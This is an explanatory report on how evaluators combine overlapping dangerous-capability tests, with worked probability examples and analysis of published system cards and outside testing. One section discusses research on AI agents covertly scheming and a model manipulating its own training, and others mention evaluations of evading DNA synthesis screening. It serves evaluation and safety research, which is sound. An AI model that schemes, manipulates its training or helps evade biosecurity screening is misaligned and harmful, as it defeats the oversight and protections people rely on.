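# Combining overlapping dangerous capability tests into one judgment

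## Why many test results can amount to little evidence

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual concerns are weapons, especially biological ones, and attacks on computer systems. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, arguing that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions about training, deployment and security.

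Evaluators cannot test for these abilities directly, since the direct test would be an attack, so they use proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a model's performance on these tasks should give strong evidence about where it stands relative to a capability threshold, the level of ability that would enable severe harm. A proxy task may be a multiple-choice question, an open question that a person marks, or a practical job that the model attempts with software tools.

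CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from a Washington research institute, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. An impressive test score is not enough to meet that standard. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, for example, but its user still needs centrifuges. Whether a model behaves as its makers intend is a separate question, because even a perfectly obedient model can help an attacker.

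Each proxy task covers only part of the path, so developers run many. A suite is the set of tests whose results evaluators use together to judge one capability of one model. In its September 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a suite for chemical and biological weapons. Experts and non-experts probed the model for help with weapons development, and biologists worked with it on a tabletop exercise. Automated tests covered virology tasks, virology questions with images, the design of DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening, and the modelling of biological sequences. From these results Anthropic drew a few conclusions, including that the model could not yet substitute for the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon. This report is about how evaluators combine many results into one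 judgment.

### Elicitation, and the names for results

A model's first answer to a plain question often understates its ability. Evaluators try to draw out its full ability through elicitation, which includes prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts, further training, and the removal of refusals. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as giving the model internet access, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which the gains from elicitation matched those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Weak elicitation can therefore make a capable model look incapable. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is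 a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

The way testers elicit a model's capabilities can give several tests a shared source of error. For example, a model trained to decline questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test whatever it knows. For that reason, Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards. The value of all those scores as evidence depends on how well that version represents the final model.

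"Pass" and "failure" are ambiguous here. Passing a virology exam is worrying, while passing a safety test is reassuring, and people may describe the same evaluation as either. Here, a crossing result is one at or above the level the evaluators set as a sign of danger, and a clear result is one below that level, but neither term is a judgment of the model as a whole. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published argument that a Google model lacked certain dangerous abilities. They held that what mattered was how strongly the results supported the argument's claims, not simply whether the model had passed or failed.

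### How a result changes the odds

"How strongly" has an exact meaning in probability theory. Here, a model is dangerous if it has the capability in question and harmless if it does not. The prior odds are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is harmless, both estimated before the test. A 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous gives odds of 1 to 4, and a 50 percent chance gives even odds.

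The likelihood ratio of a result is how probable that result is if the model is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the model is harmless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard updating rule to AI tests:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, a ratio below 1 is evidence of harmlessness, and a ratio of exactly 1 is evidence of neither.

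The strength of a test result as evidence depends on how probable that result is for a dangerous model and how probable it is for an acceptable one, but evaluators tend to report at most one of these probabilities. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack campaigns that each draw harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models. The first also succeeds against 10 percent of acceptable models, and the second against 85 percent. If the first campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for dangerous versus acceptable is 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. If the second fails, it is 0.10/0.15, or 2/3. Five independent failures of the second campaign are therefore weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the first.

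With several results, the ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of result 1 × ratio of result 2 × …

A large suite of tests gets its power from multiplying together the strength of evidence from each result. This multiplication is valid only if the results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the capability, one result doesn't help predict another. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (2024) describes a medical example in which a test whose positive result is nearly useless on its own still gives an accurate diagnosis after enough repetitions, as long as the repetitions are independent given the patient's true condition.

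### Eight hypothetical tests

Suppose a suite has eight tests for one capability. Each test gives a clear result for 30 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of harmless ones, so it gives a crossing result for 70 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones. These figures are invented. An evaluator would have to estimate the real rate of clear results among dangerous models from a positive control, meaning a model known to have the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rates they find.

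One clear result has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, so it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to 24 percent. One crossing result has a ratio of 0.70/0.05, or 14, and raises the chance from 50 percent to 93 percent.

If all eight tests come back clear and are independent, the combined ratio is (0.30/0.95)^8, or about 1 in 10,000. But if the eight tests are copies of one test, so that the first result determines the other seven, the combined ratio is that of a single test, about 1 in 3.

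| | Eight independent tests | Eight copies of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models clear on all eight | about 1 in 15,000 | 30% |
| Share of harmless models clear on all eight | 66% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of eight clear results | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 3 |
| Chance of danger afterwards, starting from even odds | about 0.01% | about 24% |

Both columns describe the same results, with all eight tests clear. They differ by a factor of more than three thousand only because they make different assumptions about how the tests relate to one another. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015), which deals with merging facts from many sources, draws the same contrast. When *n* independent sources all report a fact, the ratio for that fact is the ratio for one source, raised to the power *n*. The paper's first complication is that the sources may all be copies of one another.

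Real suites fall between the columns. Their eight tests would not be identical, but tests that have the same authors, take their questions from the same source and use the same elicitation are not independent either.

### Correlation that misleads and correlation that does not

Scores on different tests nearly always rise and fall together across models. That isn't a fault in itself, since two good tests of the same ability should agree, so checking for it is a poor way to find the problem.

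The eight tests can agree often even if they are independent once a model's status is fixed. If half the models in a population are dangerous, 62.5 percent of all models are clear on any one test. Among the models that are clear on the first test, however, 79 percent are also clear on the second, because a clear first result makes it more likely that the model is harmless. The correlation between the two tests is 0.45, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is still correct because the true capability accounts for all of the agreement.

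The problem is conditional dependence, a link between two results that remains once the model's true capability is held fixed. It arises in medicine when two diagnostic tests react to the same irrelevant feature of a sample. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (2021) describes how to recognise it: the tests agree more often than their known accuracy and the patients' disease status can explain. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (2022) explains that when the dependence is positive, the second test becomes better at finding disease in people whom the first test caught and worse in people whom it missed.

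Each of the hypothetical tests gives a crossing result for 70 percent of dangerous models. Suppose the second test catches only 40 percent of the dangerous models that the first test missed. It must then catch 83 percent of those the first test caught, so its overall rate is still 70 percent and its published accuracy is unchanged. If harmless models behave as before, a second clear result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, compared with 0.32 if the tests were independent. The second test still adds some evidence, but much less than its accuracy would suggest, and it is weakest on the dangerous models that the first test missed, which are the ones a second test is needed to catch.

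### Double counting and shared blind spots

Conditional dependence leads to two errors. The first is double counting, which means treating results that share information as if each added its full weight. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, describe it as a long-standing failure in combining data that overstates the evidence whenever reports share a source of error. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example is a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an attempt to weigh evidence about consciousness in machines, retells the story and adds a milder case, in which the man buys two different newspapers that took their stories from one wire report. The second newspaper is stronger evidence than a second copy but weaker than an independent account. Shao and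 colleagues also distinguish an exact copy, which adds nothing, from further imperfect reports from one source, each of which adds less than the one before. It is therefore wrong either to count every result in full or to discard all but the first.

Double counting can also happen within a single test. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred probes. Because the expert chooses each one based on the last reply, the probes together count as one trial.

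The second error is to overlook a shared blind spot, a cause that makes several tests miss the same capability. Suppose every test in a suite runs through the same software, which cuts the model off before it can finish a long task. A model that could complete the task will then get a clear result on every test. The cause may be absent most of the time, so the tests may look nearly independent in past data. But when it is present, all the tests miss the capability at once, and even a small chance of that limits how reassuring eight clear results can be. Discounting for the overlap seen in past results does not protect against a cause that was absent from them.

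Barrett and colleagues considered assigning numerical likelihood ratios to the Google evidence but decided not to report them, partly because the items overlapped and were not independent. They also objected that one group of tests was "less independent than the raw count suggests".

### When every finding is correct

None of this requires a mistake in any single test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, makes the argument in its most general form. It examines a plan to have AI agents carry out much of the research into keeping the next generation of agents safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Some research outputs may be wrong, but the paper also identifies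 a separate failure, in which each output is correct up to its stated uncertainty and the assessment is still overconfident because whoever combined the outputs misjudged how their uncertainties were related.

In one example, ten research papers each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, together they make scheming look unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is false, they may all fail as evidence at once, and scheming is much more likely than the number of papers suggested.

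Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlated uncertainty. The AI agents that do the research share weights, training data and training pressures, so they are prone to the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases. Everyone who works within the research process also inherits the same assumptions and methods. Some of the resulting dependencies are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to spot, because a group of findings can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if two coins are tossed and someone notes whether they matched, knowing one of these three facts does not help predict either of the others, but knowing two of them determines the third. Dependencies can also change abruptly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this would not happen fails at once.

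This argument is not an experimental result, and it concerns evidence about scheming rather than dangerous capabilities. Its logic still applies here because it depends only on how uncertain findings combine. An AI system that grades several tests can make the same error in each. Experts with similar training may overlook the same route to a weapon, and the whole suite may use a single elicitation method. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers cannot directly observe whether a deployed model would take harmful actions of its own accord. Capability evaluators have an advantage because they can often find or build a model whose ability they already know, run the suite on it, and count how often the tests miss that ability together.

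## State the claim and list what the tests share

Before evaluators can combine test results, they need to decide what claim the results are evidence for. A usable claim specifies an actor, a harmful task, how much the model helps, and a baseline, which is what the actor could do without the model. "The model is dangerous in biology" is too vague because it specifies none of these. A better claim is "People without laboratory training who use the model complete a specified virology task twice as often as similar people who have only the internet," which a trial could show to be false.

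In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI tests its model against two different claims about biology. The model meets the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It meets the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. A test of whether the model can predict which variants of a viral shell will package successfully is relevant to helping experts but hardly relevant to helping novices. OpenAI therefore uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting for High and four of biological prediction for Critical.

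OpenAI's definition of High specifies the actor and the task, but doesn't quantify "meaningful" or give a baseline. Using numbers can expose hidden problems. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines a trial in which Anthropic set its level of concern as a multiple of what people achieved with the internet alone. The internet group scored 25 percent. Ho and Berg point out that a fivefold improvement would therefore mean a score of 125 percent, and that Anthropic had not specified the range of the scale.

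A written claim also exposes the assumption that connects the tests to the harm. All four High tests rely on OpenAI's hypothesis that a main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, including troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). If novices mostly fail because they lack equipment or hands-on practice, the obstacles that sceptics stress in Ho and Berg's account, all four results become much less relevant.

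### Scores that should not be added

Once the claim is fixed, evaluators can set aside any result with a likelihood ratio close to 1. They should also set aside results that have no danger level. One of the newer tests quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) is a simulated laboratory exercise. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for it, so its result can be neither crossing nor clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists High tests, Critical tests and "additional informational assessments" under separate headings in its contents.

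Refusals are harder to classify. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, measures knowledge, defense and harm. Four-choice questions measure knowledge. Defense is how well a model holds out against an automated attacker over several turns. Harm is how usable the dangerous content is when the model complies, and the paper reports it alongside the share of requests that ended without such content.

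These scores have different units. Defense and harm are scored in points on marking schemes, the non-compliance rate is a proportion, and knowledge is measured in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of odds. Suppose model A has a knowledge score of 1 logit and complies with 80 percent of harmful requests, while model B scores 2 logits and complies with 10 percent. Adding the logits to the proportions gives 1.8 for A and 2.1 for B, so B looks more dangerous. If compliance is in percentage points instead, the totals are 81 and 12, so A looks more dangerous.

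Combining the scores into one total would not solve this. A model that knows a great deal and always refuses could get the same total as one that knows little and always complies, and the two call for different responses. Jin and colleagues therefore report a profile for each model and compare the profiles entry by entry. Among twelve commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, those with similar knowledge differed markedly in defense, and those with strong defenses did not give less usable content when they complied. The correlations between the three measures were 0.33 to 0.56. With only twelve models, these figures are rough (an approximate 95 percent interval for the highest is about zero to 0.86), so the better reason to keep the scores separate is that they measure different things.

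Jin and colleagues count refusals as part of dangerous capability because they consider an attacker who uses the model through its maker's interface. OpenAI's thresholds concern what the model could do if it did not refuse. An evaluator making a claim like OpenAI's should keep the knowledge score and use the defense score for a separate claim about safeguards.

### What tests can share

The remaining results go into a table with one row per test and one column for each feature the tests might share. Each shared feature is a possible source of conditional dependence.

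Two tests overlap most obviously when they draw on the same item pool, because a model that happens to know the answers does well on both. Separate pools by the same authors still reflect their view of what is difficult and what matters, and a step they overlooked will be missing from every test they write. Sharing a subject has a similar effect, since a model may know that part of the work well and be weak at the rest.

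Format matters because multiple-choice questions let a model rule out wrong options, while a real attacker has no list of options to work from. A shared grader can shift many scores at once. The AI judge in Jin and colleagues' study mostly ranked models in the same order as three human experts, but scored them 23.8 points higher on defense and 18.4 points higher on harm, on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. If a judge that lenient scored a whole suite against fixed thresholds, its leniency alone could push several results over them.

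The human baseline often sets the threshold, so if the same tired or poorly chosen experts take two tests, both thresholds will be too low. Thresholds based on surveys can instead be too high. OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set its thresholds on three of the Critical tests, and if those experts set them too high, a worrying model could score below all three.

The last three columns cover how evaluators ran the tests. Results from one model version can all mislead if the company releases a different version. If the tests share a weak elicitation setup, it can lower every score. If test material leaks into training data, a model can recall answers instead of working them out, and this can affect every test built from the same public material. Answers can also leak through the test software. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some early versions of the model used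 a software label containing "single_true" to infer how many correct answers to expect.

Leaked questions and lenient marking make a test more likely to show a crossing, while weak elicitation makes it more likely to come back clear. So the possibility that questions leaked doesn't make eight clear results less reassuring.

### The table for a real suite

The tables below cover OpenAI's four High tests for GPT-6 Astra and several tests of the same model by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. "Not disclosed" means not disclosed in OpenAI's system cards.

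| Test | Item pool | Authors | Subject | Format | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-select virology troubleshooting | 322 SecureBio questions | PhD-level virologists | Failed virology experiments, some with images | Pick every true statement out of 4 to 10 | Answer key, no partial credit |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions from a FutureHouse dataset | FutureHouse, with changes by OpenAI | Errors planted in published protocols | Short answer | Not disclosed |
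| Biorisk knowledge | 60 in-house questions | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting across five stages of making a biological threat | Pick one of 4 answers | Answer key |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 protocols | PhD scientists, from their own lab work | Realistic errors in unpublished protocols | Short answer | Not disclosed |
| Outside: Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Apparently the same as the first row | SecureBio | Virology troubleshooting | As in the first row | As in the first row |
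| Outside: VCT-v2, HPCT, WCB | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Biological knowledge | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Outside: Advanced Screening Evasion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Getting DNA orders past screening | Agent task | Two criteria, plus expert review of one answer |

| Test | Human baseline | Model version | Elicitation | Possible leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-select virology troubleshooting | 36 experts; threshold 31% | Astra, with refusals | Details not disclosed | Held out, according to OpenAI |
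| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 PhD scientists; threshold 54% | Astra, with refusals | Details not disclosed | Source protocols are public |
| Biorisk knowledge | Most common expert answer; threshold 80%; number of experts not disclosed | Astra, with refusals | Details not disclosed | Never published |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD experts; threshold 36.4% | Astra, with refusals | Details not disclosed | Protocols are not online |
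| Outside: VCT | Apparently the same as the first row | Pre-release version, with refusals | OpenAI's safety filters off | Several companies use the test |
| Outside: VCT-v2, HPCT, WCB | Not disclosed | Pre-release version, with refusals | OpenAI's safety filters off | Not disclosed |
| Outside: Advanced Screening Evasion | Not disclosed | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's safety filters off | Not disclosed |

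Tests with different names can share an item pool. The names used here for the virology and biorisk tests come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a biology model released in June. They also appear in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October. The Astra card lists the same two tests as "multimodal troubleshooting virology" and "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". A reader who matched tests by name would count six tests instead of four.

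OpenAI's suite does well on the item pool column because it has four separate sources of questions and a mix of formats. It does worse on subject because all four tests cover written troubleshooting of laboratory work. The thresholds also depend on few people. With twelve experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether anyone took more than one test.

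All four tests also count refusals as correct answers. Astra's training makes it decline some dangerous questions, so OpenAI uses this rule to get a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to those added refusals.

In the published figures, this rule affects only one of the four results, biorisk knowledge. Astra scored 63.33 percent on that test without the adjustment and 90 percent with it, and the threshold is 80 percent. Out of 60 questions, it answered 38 correctly and refused 16. If the refused questions are left out, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86 percent, which is still above the threshold, provided the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The virology test and TroubleshootingBench cross without any adjustment, and ProtocolQA is clear either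 way.

ProtocolQA also has the most public source material of the tests. Leakage would have raised its score, so leakage cannot explain why it came out clear.

Gaps like those in the grader and elicitation columns are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. An outside reader should treat an empty cell as a feature the tests may share. For instance, only OpenAI can rule out that one AI judge marked both short-answer tests, in which case its errors could affect both scores.

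### One item pool in two companies' reports

Different companies' results can also share a test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks that SecureBio built for AI agents. An agent must design DNA fragments that assemble into a longer sequence, disguise fragments so that synthesis companies' screening misses them, and write code for a robot that handles liquids. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to these tasks in their model cards. If each company reports that its model beat the experts at designing fragments, both reports rest on the same test, so they are not independent confirmation that AI has reached this level.

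The pool is small, with at most ten variants of each task and 9 to 13 biologists in each human baseline. The tasks also share an irrelevant demand, programming in Python. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that the human experts fell behind most consistently on coding. Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, and some of that agreement between tasks probably reflects programming skill. SecureBio suggests that the screening task, where humans were most competitive, may be the most relevant to biosecurity.

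Liu and colleagues chose the tasks as successive steps on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence, so success at one step doesn't confirm success at another. A claim that the model can take someone along the whole route requires success at every step, including those that nobody tested.

Labs also share the virology questions. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's description of VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. OpenAI does not call its 322 SecureBio questions VCT, but it gives the same average expert score, 22.1 percent, that Ho and Berg report for VCT.

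### How independent an outside evaluator is

If the questions are the same, SecureBio's VCT score for Astra is close to a repeat of OpenAI's own result. OpenAI reports 55.78 percent, or 63.11 percent with refusals counted as correct, which implies that Astra refused about 7 percent of the questions. Excluding refused questions, as SecureBio does, would put OpenAI's figure at about 60 percent, close to SecureBio's 57.8 percent. This suggests that both organisations ran the test properly, but adds little evidence about what the model could do in a laboratory.

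The new items in SecureBio's other tests gave a different picture of Astra's progress, which copies of VCT could not have done. Astra set a record on VCT, but it scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), with 65.9 percent against 66.5. On WCB, the score fell from 67.6 to 61.6 percent.

An evaluator's own items guard against errors in the developer's questions, authors and marking, but not against errors in what the developer supplies. Testing the same model version is fine when the claim is about that version, but SecureBio tested a pre-release version, so its results apply to the released model only if later changes made little difference. The developer also controls the time and the settings. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings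 four days later, and got updated versions on November 6, a week before its final report. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio says it aims to follow published guidelines for independent assessments and acknowledges that OpenAI made suggestions.

Access to several configurations of one model can partly make up for this. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested the same underlying model with all its safeguards, with only the outer filters off, and with no biological safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening, unlike earlier models that SecureBio had tested in this way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. That change is evidence about the safeguards and should not change the estimate of the model's underlying capability.

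## Measure how much the questions and tests overlap

A table of shared features lists possible sources of overlap but doesn't show how much overlap there is. Measurement starts with the questions within a single test, because questions overlap for the same reasons that tests do.

### Similar questions in one test

Test authors often write several questions about one protocol, template or scenario. Because these questions depend on the same understanding of the scenario, a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster and use the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, to measure how alike the answers within it are. ρ is 0 if answers from the same cluster are no more alike than answers from different clusters, and 1 if the answer to one question determines the rest in its cluster.

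Kaur corrects for clusters with a standard formula. If a cluster contains *m* questions on average, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of questions ÷ design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would measure the model's score as precisely as the actual questions do. The formula comes from the variance of the total score. When questions are independent, this is the sum of their individual variances. In a cluster of *m* questions, each question also adds ρ times the variance of one question for each of the other *m* − 1 questions it is correlated with.

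With 25 questions per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a test of 500 questions is about as precise as one with 147 independent questions. The weak correlation has a large effect because each question is correlated with 24 others.

Adding questions to existing clusters soon stops helping. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, however many questions the clusters contain. With 20 clusters and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 200, so expanding the test from 500 questions to 2,000 raises the effective sample size only from 147 to 183. Writing questions about new scenarios is better. This choice matters most in fields where questions are costly. *Enough is enough*, an online post about the diminishing returns from longer benchmarks, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of such fields.

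OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions on 52 protocols, three per protocol. If ρ, the correlation between results on questions about the same protocol, is 0.1, the test gives as much information as 130 independent questions. If ρ is 0.5, it gives as much as 78. This difference can determine whether a result is clearly above the threshold, which is 36.4 percent for this test. Suppose a model scores 45 percent. With 156 independent questions, an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 37 to 53 percent, entirely above the threshold. With 78, the interval runs from 34 to 56 percent and includes the threshold.

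Evaluators can estimate ρ from existing results by checking whether scores differ between protocols by more than they would by chance. Few outsiders can do this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers, and none reported the dependence between prompts.

### What counts as one trial

A sample size means little unless the evaluator states the unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic ran 328 test prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one unit, the rate is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

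However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses. A claim about what users will encounter needs the rate per response, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If Anthropic counted a prompt if any of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful responses, which is 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the total.

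The 1,640 responses are also not independent. According to the report, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, far more often than a typical prompt did, so responses to the same prompt are correlated. With clusters of five, the effective sample size is 1,640 if the correlation ρ is 0, about 547 if it is 0.5, and 328 if it is 1. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish the unit, the number of responses per prompt, and either ρ or the effective sample size.

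### When the shortcut is too rough

The design effect gives the right variance, which is enough to plan the size of a test or put a rough margin around a mid-range score, but it can be badly wrong about rare events. Kaur warns against using an effective sample size in formulas for independent trials as if it were a real count, and recommends a beta-binomial model when clustering matters. That model gives each cluster its own rate of harmful responses, drawn from a distribution that the analyst fits to the data.

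How often would a model that responds harmfully 1 percent of the time produce no harmful responses to 500 prompts, grouped in 20 clusters of 25 with ρ = 0.1?

| Method | Chance of no harmful response in 500 prompts |
|---|---|
| Treat all prompts as independent | 0.7% |
| Use the effective sample size of 147 | 23% |
| Beta-binomial model | 8% |

Ignoring the clusters makes a result with zero events look about thirteen times rarer than it is, so an evaluator who saw one would be much too reassured. The shortcut overcorrects, making that result look almost three times as likely as it is, because the chance of zero events depends on how harm is spread over the clusters as well as on the variance.

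A hierarchical model extends the same idea to several levels, such as responses within prompts, prompts within templates, and templates within topics. It works better when clusters are nested or differ greatly in size. It can also account for uncertainty about ρ, which is large when a test has only a few clusters.

### From questions to whole tests

To measure overlap between tests, evaluators need scores from many models. They put the models in rows and the tests in columns, then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Eight tests give 28 correlations, which are hard to take in at once.

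Principal component analysis replaces the test scores with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variation between models each combination captures. The amount each one captures is its eigenvalue, written λ. If one combination captures nearly all the variation, the tests rank models in nearly the same way.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, turn the eigenvalues into a single figure, the effective dimensionality:

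effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

The formula gives 1 if a single combination accounts for all the variation, and *K* if *K* combinations account for equal amounts of it. For example, two tests with a correlation of 0.96 have eigenvalues of 1.96 and 0.04. The result is 4 ÷ 3.84, or 1.04, so the second test adds almost nothing to the ranking of models.

That example comes from Sha and Zhao's analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Two of the six, a set of reasoning tasks called BBH and a test of academic subjects called MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in the seven subgroups of models they checked. All six scores together had an effective dimensionality of 1.7.

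Even so, individual models departed far from the general pattern. The model with the best average over the six benchmarks ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark. This matters when judging whether one model is dangerous, because two tests can rank thousands of models similarly and still disagree about that model.

A test's named categories are a poor guide to its breadth. Sha and Zhao found that a test of whether models can call software functions had 20 named categories but an effective dimensionality of 1.5. A practical coding benchmark with no named categories had an effective dimensionality of 29, although only eight or nine of those dimensions stood out from chance. Sha and Zhao therefore use this measure to screen for redundancy and treat it as an upper limit on breadth, not a count of abilities. On pass/fail data, it is roughly twice as high as it should be.

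Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, looked for redundancy among tests of AI agents. They ran 16 configurations (eight models, each with two sets of supporting software) on 54 benchmarks. One shared factor accounted for most of the variation in scores. They then picked benchmarks one at a time to represent the rankings across the full set. After 12 picks, each of the other 42 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already picked.

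Shi and colleagues conclude that the remaining benchmarks add little information about how models rank. That may be fair for a leaderboard, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in ranks unexplained, and differences in a dangerous skill could be part of that half. Benchmarks of specialised skills, including LabBench, which covers biology research, were the hardest to predict from the others.

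They also found overlap between tasks within the same benchmark. Ranking the configurations on three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark gave an average correlation of 0.92 with the full benchmark's ranking. For CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with varied tasks, the correlation was only 0.75, so shortening that test would lose more information.

Shi and colleagues' table has 16 rows, which is very few for 54 benchmarks. Sha and Zhao show that for *T* tests and *N* models, scores that are pure noise have an effective dimensionality of about *TN* ÷ (*T* + *N*). For this table that is about 12, so 54 unrelated benchmarks would still have had an effective dimensionality of only about 12. The rows are also clustered, because each model appears twice.

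### A single factor behind many scores

Factor analysis describes the same kind of table with an explicit model of where scores come from. In its simplest form,

score on a test = loading × shared factor + a part unique to that test

A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. Principal components mix shared variation with noise and variation specific to each test, whereas factor analysis is designed to separate the shared variation from the rest.

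Studies of general benchmarks keep finding one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that such a factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variance in a different dataset of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks.

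Hazard tests also partly measure this general ability. Ai2, a research institute, analysed WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It found that WMDP scores followed general reasoning more closely than safety. If a model does well on both WMDP and a general science exam, the evaluator may therefore have measured much the same ability twice.

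### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores treat every question as equally useful. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how useful each one is. Its common two-parameter version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. A statistical program estimates all three from a large table of which models got which questions right.

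A question provides *a*²P(1 − P) units of information about a model, where *a* is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of success. For a given discrimination, this is greatest when P is 50 percent, which happens when the model's ability matches the question's difficulty. A question with a discrimination of 2 then provides 1 unit of information. For a model 2 units more able, the chance of success is 98 percent and the same question provides only 0.07 units, so it would take fourteen such questions to provide as much information as one matched to the model's ability.

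The RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to biology tests whose subject matter has both beneficial and harmful uses. It combined the theory with a scheme for interpreting the tasks, to learn what new models can do that earlier ones could not. Many tasks no longer gave any information, but others still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

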